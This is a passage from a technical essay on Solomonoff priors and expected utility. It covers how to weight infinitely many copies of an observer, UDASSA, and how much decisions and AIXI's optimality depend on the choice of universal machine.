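Dai replied that the proposal would make more sense if reality consisted of such machines, but asked how we could know this and which machine it would be. Dai also asked why we should care only about the bits that a machine prints, and not about its internal computation. A program whose output starts 3↑↑↑3 seconds into a history still has to compute everything that happened before. If those events matter too, Dai argued, they greatly reduce how much we care about the period that the program prints.

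This objection concerns the central step of the argument. If we value everything a program computes and discount it from the start of the computation, deleting part of the output makes no difference, because step n of x still comes at step n of the hidden computation and counts for γ^n. Apart from the factor they share, the programs that delete different numbers of steps then give step n a combined weight of at most γ^n, and the effective discount disappears. If we instead fix how much we care about each program in total and divide that evenly among the steps it computes, the first printed second receives less than one part in 3↑↑↑3.

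Squark's reply addressed the choice of machine but not the hidden computation. Squark suggested that only the product of the utility function and the prior is meaningful, so changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function. If the utility function can be any bounded function, the prior determines only how this product behaves in the long run. But Squark maintained that computable utility functions can't remove the extra weight of easily definable places. This claim is too strong in general, because the utility function that accepts only lawful histories from a particular Big Bang is computable and removes that weight. The claim is more plausible for utility functions that assign value to the same things wherever a sequence begins.

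Squark's definition of utility excludes the hidden computation because the function's only input is the printed sequence. This is a choice about what to value, and it has an odd consequence for the agent at step 1,000. If the printed sequence begins at step 1,100, the agent exists only in the hidden part of the computation. Its actions then matter only through their effects on the output, and its own life and everything else before step 1,100 have no value in themselves.

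## Many copies inside one computation: how to weight locations

The recurrences in the previous section came from different programs, each starting the same history at a different point. A single program can also contain the same thing many times. Tamsin Leake, who works on the theory of agents, gives the examples of a Game of Life pattern that grows forever and a program that runs all other programs. Either might contain the same observer in infinitely many places. The prior fixes the weight of the whole program, 2^-20 for a program of 20 bits, but doesn't determine how to divide this weight among the copies.

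Infinitely many copies can't have equal shares that add up to one, because the total is infinite if each share is positive and zero if each share is zero. We could instead take the limit of proportions in larger and larger regions, but that limit can depend on the order in which we include the copies. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we count 1, 2, 3, 4, …, but only a third are if we count 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, although both lists contain every number once.

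If we stop dividing and count every copy in full, one program with infinitely many happy copies makes expected utility infinite. Excluding infinite universes wouldn't help, because the number of copies would still be unbounded and its expected value would diverge, as in Hänni's example of the simulated lives.

### Two ways to divide the weight

In *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, Leake argued that Solomonoff's prior breaks both expected utility and anthropic probabilities (probabilities about which observer one is) unless later steps of a computation count for less. A commenter objected that the weights of prefix-free programs already sum to at most 1. Leake replied that this is enough if a program's output is what one agent observes, but if the program is an entire world, the question of "where are you in time" remains.

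Number the locations 1, 2, 3 and so on. A commenter proposed using the universal prior a second time, on these numbers, so that location n in the output of program p has the weight

2^-ℓ(p) × 2^-K(n).

Leake preferred shares proportional to 1/n², which give

2^-ℓ(p) × 6/(π²n²).

The factor 6/π², about 0.61, makes Leake's shares sum to exactly 1. By Kraft's inequality, the universal shares sum to less than 1.

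Leake found the inverse square more natural and much simpler than invoking the universal prior twice. Another advantage is that an agent can compute it. But the exponent 2 is arbitrary, since any exponent above 1 gives a finite total. With an exponent of 1.1 instead, location 10^100 would have about 10^89 times as much weight.

The reply in the thread argued that using one measure of complexity for everything is simpler still, and more consistent with Solomonoff's method. Suppose an agent predicts its own observations with a universal prior. One program for those observations runs the world p, finds location n and prints what the observer there perceives. Its length is about ℓ(p) + K(n) bits plus a constant, so universal location weights are already part of the agent's predictions. This is a good reason to use the same weights for beliefs about where one is, but a weaker reason to use them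 for deciding how much each copy matters.

The last argument in the exchange was that the universal weight, 2^-K(n), dominates the inverse-square weight. Like every computable summable discount, the inverse square is at most a constant times 2^-K(n). The reverse does not hold, because the ratio of the universal weight to the inverse-square weight grows at least as fast as a constant times n/(log n)². The table omits the unknown constant from the universal weights.

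| Location | Inverse-square weight | Universal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^-7 | at least 10^-5 |
| 10^100 | 6 × 10^-201 | at least 10^-4 |
| Typical location just after 10^100 | 6 × 10^-201 | at most about 10^-97 |
| All locations after 1,000 | 6 × 10^-4 | at least 0.07 |
| All locations after 10^100 | 6 × 10^-101 | at least 0.002 |

For prediction, dominance limits how surprised an observer can be. Learning that one is at a typical location near 10^100 carries about 665 bits of surprise under the inverse-square weights, but at most about 349 bits plus a constant under the universal ones. Observations don't test weights that express how much an agent cares about each copy, so dominance is a weaker reason to use the universal weights for that purpose.

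### Copies that never differ

Another commenter thought we don't need to choose shares if the locations are identical, because the program's weight is enough when nobody at any copy will ever find a difference. Indeed, if every copy has the same value v and the shares add up to 1, the weighted average is v whatever the shares are.

Leake answered that the copies might differ only after a certain time, and that this later period may be what one is trying to predict or plan for. Suppose all the copies face the same choice and, being identical when they make it, choose alike. One option benefits only the copy at location 1,000, and the other gives the same benefit to each copy after location 10^100. Which option is better depends entirely on the location weights. Under the inverse-square weights, the first is better by a factor of about 10^94. Under the universal weights, the second is better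 by a factor of about 200, if we ignore the constants.

### Slow computers and crowded schedules

The two weightings differ most in whether the time a computer takes to reach a location matters. In one of Leake's thought experiments, a computer pauses the simulation that contains you and calculates the billionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the simulation resumes at normal speed, and otherwise it resumes a trillion times slower. You then notice that you still exist. Leake says that under Solomonoff's prior without a time penalty, this is no evidence about the digit, because it shows that something is running you but not how fast. With a quadratic penalty, it is some evidence that the digit is even.

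Suppose the slow speed applies from the start. Step s of the simulation then happens at step 10^12 × s of the computation, and its inverse-square weight falls by a factor of 10^24. Its universal weight falls by at most a constant factor, because adding a multiplication instruction turns a program for s into one for 10^12 × s. Slowness is therefore evidence about location under time-penalised weights, but little or no evidence under universal weights.

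Leake argues from the time penalty that our existence is evidence against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch. In a similar setup, a computer simulates a person who watches a device produce random bits, and at every bit it continues the simulation both ways. After N bits there are 2^N copies, which we can place at locations 2^N to 2^(N+1) − 1. Friends of Leake argued that the growing number of copies makes up for the shrinking share of each. Leake replied that they had ignored the delay, since step N comes about 2^N units of computing time in the future.

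The conclusion depends on the weighting. Under inverse-square weights, the copies after N bits have a combined weight of about 0.6 × 2^-(N+1), which for N = 100 is 2 × 10^-31. Under the universal weights, N random bits and a program for N are enough to specify any one copy, so each has a weight of at least a constant times 2^-N × 2^-K(N). All 2^N copies together then have a weight of at least a constant times 2^-K(N), which for N = 100 is a constant times 10^-4. Leake's friends are right under these weights, apart from the slow decline of 2^-K(N).

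The program that runs all programs raises a further difficulty for the inverse square, because the weight of a step depends on the schedule. The program can't finish one program before starting the next, so at stage N it might run one more step of each of the first N programs on its list. Program i then takes its first step at location i(i + 1)/2. If the list is in order of length, a 100-bit program is number 2^100 or later, so its first step has an inverse-square weight below 2^-398. Another schedule runs program 1 at every second step, program 2 at every fourth, program 3 at every eighth and so on. Program i then starts at location 2^(i−1), and the 100-bit program's first step has a weight below 2 to the minus 2^100.

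Nobody inside the simulated worlds could notice which schedule the computer follows, and the universal weights hardly depend on it. The text of a self-delimiting 100-bit program and the schedule together determine where the program's first step occurs, so that location has a weight of at least a constant times 2^-100 under either schedule. More generally, any computable renumbering of the locations changes K(n) by at most a constant. This insensitivity to the schedule seems a better argument for the universal weights than simplicity, and I find no comparable defence of the inverse square in the exchange.

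### Why any summable weighting gives a finite total

Finiteness doesn't decide between the two proposals. Let v(p, n) be the value of the copy at location n in the output of program p, and suppose that no copy is worth more than b in absolute value. If the location weights wₙ have the finite total W, then

|U| ≤ Σ 2^-ℓ(p) Σ wₙ |v(p, n)| ≤ bW,

where the first sum runs over programs and the second over locations. As with a summable discount, the inner sum is at most bW, and the program weights add up to at most 1. With b = 1 and Leake's weights, the total lies between −1 and 1, even if every program contains infinitely many copies.

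The weightings differ if later copies can be worth more, perhaps because they live in larger civilisations. Suppose the copy at location n is worth √n. The inverse-square total is about 1.59, but the universal total is infinite because the universal weights decline more slowly. The universal weights give a finite total for a non-negative, computable value g(n) only if g is bounded. If the sum of 2^-K(n) g(n) were finite, the products would form a summable weighting that an algorithm can approximate from below. Up to a constant factor, 2^-K(n) is at least as large as every such weighting, so g(n) could never exceed some constant.

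### UDASSA

The universal location weights belong to an older theory, UDASSA, about how observers should reason about their place in the world. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai proposed the theory on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011.

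Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) combines two ideas, the universal distribution (UD) and the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA). The universal distribution is the universal prior applied to information patterns of every kind, including universes, observers and whole numbers. Finney calls a pattern's probability its measure. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment, a piece of experience too short to contain any noticeable change, as a random draw from all observer-moments. Finney connects the two ideas with the principle, which he calls relatively vague, that you are more likely to be a pattern with high measure. He admits that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and restricts the comparison to patterns similar to us in nature and complexity.

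Finney suspected that observers like us get most of their measure from programs with two parts. The first part, U, creates a universe, and the second, x, selects an observer in it. Together they contribute

2^-ℓ(U) × 2^-ℓ(x)

to the observer's measure. Both parts can be short compared with a program that stores every detail of the observer directly. Christiano uses this to deal with infinite universes. An observer who exists at some 56-digit step number without any pattern needs a selector of about 200 bits, so a short description of the universe doesn't give that observer a short description too.

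In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney stresses that "copies count", even exact ones. Two copies of you that are equally easy to find together have twice the measure of one. But the selectors for a given universe are prefix-free, so all your copies in it, even if there are infinitely many, have a combined measure of at most 2^-ℓ(U). A universe that repeats you forever therefore has at most a limited advantage over an equally complex universe that contains you once, in an easy-to-find place.

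One odd result of the choice of selectors is that a simulation counts more on a thicker computer. Christiano considers a simulation of a person on a computer two atoms thick, which we could split into two computers one atom thick that each run the same simulation. If the thick computer counts only once, splitting it doubles the amount of experience, which he finds hard to accept. Under UDASSA, the thick computer counts twice from the start because selectors can point to either layer, so splitting it doesn't change the total.

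A commenter asked whether the person in the thick computer should then be indifferent between moving to a thin one and a coin flip that might end the simulation. Both options halve the expected measure. Another commenter suggested that a selector could find the computer once and then follow it through time. Losing a layer would barely lengthen such a selector, so the measure would hardly change.

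King and Ravid, in *UDASSA*, explain that the theory is universal in the sense that its likelihood ratio to any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on how complicated the other assumption is. This is dominance again, applied to observer-moments. The bound doesn't extend to uncomputable worlds, which both Finney and Dai saw as a problem. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discussed Dai's thought experiment about halting oracles. The universal distribution gives such devices probability zero, so it seems a poor foundation unless we are certain that they can't exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, feared that an AI built on the theory would never believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. Dai had by then moved away from the theory, but still thought it could be a step towards a more general account of rationality.

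### Measure as a limit on value

Dai's later proposal about parts of universes, which the previous section introduced, uses measure differently. Each mathematical structure has a measure μ, its "fraction of all math", which might shrink exponentially with the length of the structure's definition. Utility is a fraction of the total achievable value, so a structure S satisfies

0 ≤ U(S) ≤ μ(S).

A perfect utopia reaches the upper limit and a complete dystopia has utility 0. Parts that an agent values separately, such as periods of time or branches, have their own limits. If the measures of separate parts add up to no more than the measure of the whole, infinitely many copies can't raise the total above μ(S). In UDASSA, the measures are the probabilities themselves, not just upper limits.

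Yudkowsky was suspicious about later events partly because he distinguished belief from reality. He could see why a prior for forming beliefs should depend on description length, but not why the amount of reality in an event should match the information needed to locate it. He called Dai's measure "reality-fluid" to remind himself that he didn't understand it. He still found the idea interesting in connection with the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our early place in history that few people will come after us. Advanced civilisations might save most of their energy until the universe is nearly over. If late observers have little measure, our early position is no evidence against such a future.

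A calculation illustrates Squark's reply about Boltzmann brains. Suppose a fluctuation produces such a brain with probability ε at each time step, forever. The expected number of brains is infinite for any ε > 0, so their expected total weight is also infinite if all locations have equal weight. If the location weights instead add up to at most 1, the expected total weight is at most ε.

The weighting determines how small ε must be. If ordinary observers exist at every step from 10^60 to 2 × 10^60, their combined inverse-square weight is about 3 × 10^-61, and Boltzmann brains outweigh them if ε is larger. Under the universal weights, the ordinary observers' combined weight is at least a constant times 10^-5, so a far higher rate of fluctuations would be harmless. Weights that fall too steeply can therefore let Boltzmann brains outweigh ordinary observers who evolve late.

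A penalty on computing time may create a similar problem. One commenter on Leake's post suspected that it would favour programs that compute your brain accurately at this moment and only approximate everything else. If such a program reaches your present experience 10^20 times sooner than a full simulation, its inverse-square weight is 10^40 (about 2^133) times larger. It therefore has more weight overall unless its extra instructions take more than about 133 bits.

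## How far the answer depends on the choice of universal machine

Many of the bounds so far contain a constant that depends on the universal machine. The constant does not affect whether expected utility is finite, but it can change which of two options has the higher expected utility. There are infinitely many universal machines, and Dai saw no candidate for a uniquely suitable one and did not know what a justification for choosing one would look like.

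### The invariance bound

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate V, there is a translating program p with the following property: if U's input starts with p, U treats the rest exactly as V would. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, derives the bound by counting only these inputs. The coin flips begin with p with probability 2^-ℓ(p), and the output then begins with x with probability M_V(x). Other inputs can only add to the total, so M_U(x) is at least 2^-ℓ(p) M_V(x). A program q that translates in the other direction gives the same inequality with the machines exchanged. Together,

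2^-ℓ(q) M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(p) M_U(x) for every finite string x.

The constants don't depend on the length of x, but they may be enormous. If each translator is 100 bits long, the two priors can differ by a factor of about 10^30 in either direction.

The bound requires a strong kind of universality. A machine that merely copies its input can print every finite string, but, as Young points out, it gives a run of n zeros probability 2^-n, while a machine that prints only zeros gives that run probability 1. No constant factor bounds the ratio between these probabilities for every n. Bédard mentions a machine that can run every program but accepts programs only in unary, as rows of 1s. Translating programs for this machine lengthens them by far more than a fixed number of bits.

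According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Whether expected utility is finite does not depend on this choice. For bounded utility, the earlier proof works for any probability measure. For unbounded utility, the invariance bound extends from finite beginnings to sets of infinite histories. Switching from U to V therefore multiplies the expected value of a non-negative utility function by at most 2^ℓ(p), with another constant factor if we rescale the priors, so if the expected value is infinite on one universal machine, it is infinite on all of them.

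Rankings are less secure. Suppose we compare options A and B on machine U. Let G be A's expected advantage, counting only the histories in which A does better, and let L be B's expected advantage in the histories in which B does better. A is the better option on U if G exceeds L. But V may shrink G by a factor of 2^ℓ(q) and enlarge L by a factor of 2^ℓ(p), so the bound guarantees that A is also better on V only if

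G > 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(q)) L.

With two 100-bit translators, G has to be about 10^60 times as large as L. The machines always agree if B never does better than A, because L is then zero.

### Exchanging two codewords

On the toy machine, the codeword 0 prints 000… and the codeword 10 prints 0101…. Suppose we swap these two codewords and leave the rest of the machine unchanged. Option A has utility 1 if the world is 000…, option B has utility 1 if it is 0101…, and each has utility 0 otherwise.

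| Expected utility | Original machine | Codewords exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, pays in 000… | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Option B, pays in 0101… | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A is better on the first machine and B on the second, although the options and the worlds are the same. The two priors never differ by more than a factor of 2. If B yields r instead of 1, which option is better depends on the machine whenever r is between 1/2 and 2.

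Even when utility is bounded, the choice of universal machine can bring expected utility close to the utility of any computable history. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that a mixture of a universal prior with any computable hypothesis is itself a universal prior. We can therefore choose a machine whose prior gives 99.9% of the weight to a single computable history and 0.1% to the original prior. If utility lies between −B and B, its expected value is then within 0.002B of the utility of that history.

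### Why evidence doesn't remove the constant

The usual reply is that evidence corrects a bad choice of machine. Neth discusses a "gruesome" machine on which some 0s followed by endless 1s are simpler than endless 0s. After ten 0s, its prior might assign a high probability to a 1, but another 0 would refute the hypothesis that the endless 1s start there. Evidence also brings the toy machines' probabilities close together. Once the output has begun with 0101, the pattern 0101… has 32/33 of the remaining weight on the original machine and 64/65 on the altered one.

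For prediction, the constant matters through its logarithm. The total surprise at a string, −log M(x), differs between two universal machines by at most the length of a translator. A factor of 10^30 therefore adds at most about 100 bits to the total surprise, however long the prediction continues.

An expected utility over the whole prior contains the full factor of 10^30, and no evidence reduces it. An updateless agent can respond to what it observes, but if one decision affects two worlds in which it has observed the same things, it still weights those worlds by their prior probabilities.

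Agents that do update have a similar problem when they must act before the evidence arrives. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some universal machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" has a very short program. With unlimited evidence, the friend's estimates would converge with everyone else's, but that doesn't help someone who must decide now whether to open the door.

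Even for prediction, the guarantee depends more heavily on the choice of machine if the predictor only approximates the ideal one. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected log loss is at most η bits above the minimum under the prior it was trained on. They test it under another prior that gives no environment more than C times its old weight, and their bound on the average error is proportional to log C + Cη. An exact predictor has η = 0, so its bound is proportional to log C. If a change of machine makes C equal to 2^100, the bound for an approximate predictor is useful only if η is not much larger than 2^-100.

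Squark and a reader argued about the same issue for the glider maximiser, which needs a code for reading Game of Life histories from binary sequences. Squark claimed that the choice of code hardly matters, because switching codes changes probabilities by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of translating between them. The reader thought this factor was large. Squark replied that changing the universal machine has an effect of similar size, which becomes negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The reader objected that a factor of 2^K is acceptable in prediction because it causes at most K errors, but here it applies to utilities, and an agent can't get evidence about those in the same way.

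Squark answered with three codes. One reads 1 as a full cell, another reads 0 as a full cell, and the third computes each cell from all the bits so far. Under all three, the agent's action would have very similar effects on the number of gliders. The reader then described a code that favours histories in which some silly action is right. Such a code need not be much longer than the rule for choosing the silly action. Squark agreed that the prior over Game of Life histories depends on the code, but argued that a universal machine producing the same silly action would have to be about equally complex.

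This answer shows that the code adds no new kind of arbitrariness, but the existing arbitrariness remains. The reader's objection still applies to any agent that takes its expectations over the whole prior.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can perform with an unfortunate choice of universal machine. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a summable discount, and finitely many actions and perceptions, so expected utility is finite and a best policy exists.

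Their first construction makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1. Starting from a universal machine U, they define a new machine:

1. The new machine reads m coin flips before doing anything else.
2. It then runs U on the rest of the input, but reverses the agent's action at each step for which the corresponding flip was 1.
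3. The action that reaches the environment is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent chose.

The agent's choices have no effect on the probabilities of its first m perceptions, and later rewards don't count, so all policies have the same value. For example, suppose the agent acts for one step in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Half of the weight is on programs that reverse the action, so both actions are worth 1/2.

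The new machine is universal because a string of m zeros turns it back into U. Leike and Hutter consider it unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits. The indifference also disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

A second construction, the "dogmatic prior", needs a much smaller distortion. It starts with any computable policy π and a small number ε. The new prior gives a weight of ε/2 to the original universal mixture and 1/2 to a hypothesis that behaves exactly like that mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Nothing the agent observes while following π changes the relative weights of the two. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because it can bring rewards only under the original mixture, which has that share of the total weight. So whenever following π is worth more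 than ε under the original mixture, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original one with at most 7 extra bits. Imitation in the other direction takes more bits, because the translator must include descriptions of π and the original machine, but a simple dogma has a short description. A short translator in one direction therefore does not prevent bad decisions.

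Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent dogmatic about this policy earns 1/3 on average, less than it would by guessing randomly. If the agent cared only about the next reward, the threat of losing later rewards would not affect it and it would predict well.

These constructions undermine several claims that AIXI is optimal:

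- With a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, in the histories that the policy can lead to.
- AIXI has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only if the measure uses the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum on another machine, while on a suitable machine an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.
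- AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But so is every other policy, because for any rival there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the machine. One could require short translators to and from some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they emulate one another, which failed because the stationary distribution it required doesn't exist.

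BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, uses additional exploration to come arbitrarily close to the best available value on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet this guarantee after entering a trap it can't escape, since it may still be doing as well as any agent could from there.

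### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction can't use two of their standard replies together. When critics say that the prior depends on the machine, defenders answer that different universal priors converge as evidence accumulates. When critics say that no algorithm can compute the prior, defenders answer that an agent can use a computable approximation. But computable approximations need not converge with one another.

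The reason is that, as shown earlier, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. For example, the measure for fair coin flips gives probability zero to 000…, while a different computable prior may give it probability one. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn the same evidence. Defenders therefore have to give up either guaranteed convergence or a prior that an agent can use.

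The loss of convergence makes little difference to an expected utility over the whole prior, because convergence depends on accumulating evidence and this expectation is taken before any arrives. It is the extreme short-run case, and Neth notes that short-run subjectivity remains even if long-run convergence is granted for the sake of argument.

Replacing M with an approximation matters more than changing the universal machine. Bounded utility still has a finite expected value under every approximation, but the invariance bound no longer holds. A bet that pays 1 in the world 000… is worth 0 under fair coin flips and 1 under the prior that is certain of 000…, so no constant factor connects the two values. An unbounded utility can even have a finite expected value under an approximation and an infinite one under M. The number of 0s before the first 1, the earlier example, does so when the approximation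 is fair coin flips.

### A change of machine as a change of values

Squark, following the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, holds that only the product of the prior and the utility function is meaningful. For two universal machines U and V, let h be the weight V gives to a history divided by the weight U gives to it. The expected value of a utility function u on V then equals the expected value of h × u on U. By the invariance bound, h lies between two positive constants, so h × u is bounded if u is.

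For the toy machines, h is 1/2 at 000…, 2 at 0101… and 1 everywhere else. An agent that uses the altered machine and values the two payments equally makes the same choices as one that uses the original machine and values them at 1/2 and 2. A disagreement between agents that use the two machines can therefore be described as one about probabilities or about values.

Dividing the product of probability and utility differently can change whether the utility function is continuous, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose every history has utility 1 on the altered machine. On the original machine, the equivalent utility function gives 1/2 to 000… but 1 to histories that start with many 0s and then vary irregularly. As the initial run of 0s gets longer, these histories converge to 000… while their utility stays at 1, so the function isn't even upper semicontinuous.

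Garrabrant's post *terminal and instrumental beliefs* explains probabilities as degrees of caring. Assigning 90% probability to heads means caring nine times as much about the futures where the coin lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Someone who does so would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but needn't want it to land heads. Garrabrant says that someone who fundamentally accepts Occam's razor can be wrong about what it implies for a particular coin, but not about accepting the razor itself. A commenter instead took the probabilities to measure how real each possibility is. On that view, to choose a universal machine is to make a claim about reality, though nobody has proposed a way to test it.

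On Garrabrant's view, the agent with a dogmatic prior cares mostly about worlds that punish deviation and has made no mistake about the world. The friend who expects Bigfoot could give the same defence, and Matolcsi finds it unsatisfying to treat that estimate as a matter of taste. Yet in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a later post in the same series, Matolcsi accepts that the weights on worlds are value judgements, but rejects Garrabrant's preference for mathematically simple worlds. Matolcsi gives simple worlds about 0.1% of the total weight and divides the rest among other distributions, including one that favours dramatic worlds. The value obtainable from each distribution is capped, so the total stays finite without a universal prior. Matolcsi still expects to act mostly for the sake of simple worlds, because people who observe lawful physics seem best placed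 to influence them.

Dai later suggested that Solomonoff's weights only limit how much one can care about each part of reality. On this view the choice of machine matters less, because the limits on two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor and an agent may choose weights below both. On the original toy machine, the limits for 000… and 0101… are 1/2 and 1/4, and on the altered one they are 1/4 and 1/2. An agent that gives each world a weight of 1/4 respects the limits of both machines and is indifferent between options A and B. But other weights within the same limits favour A or B, so the choice between them depends on the agent's values.
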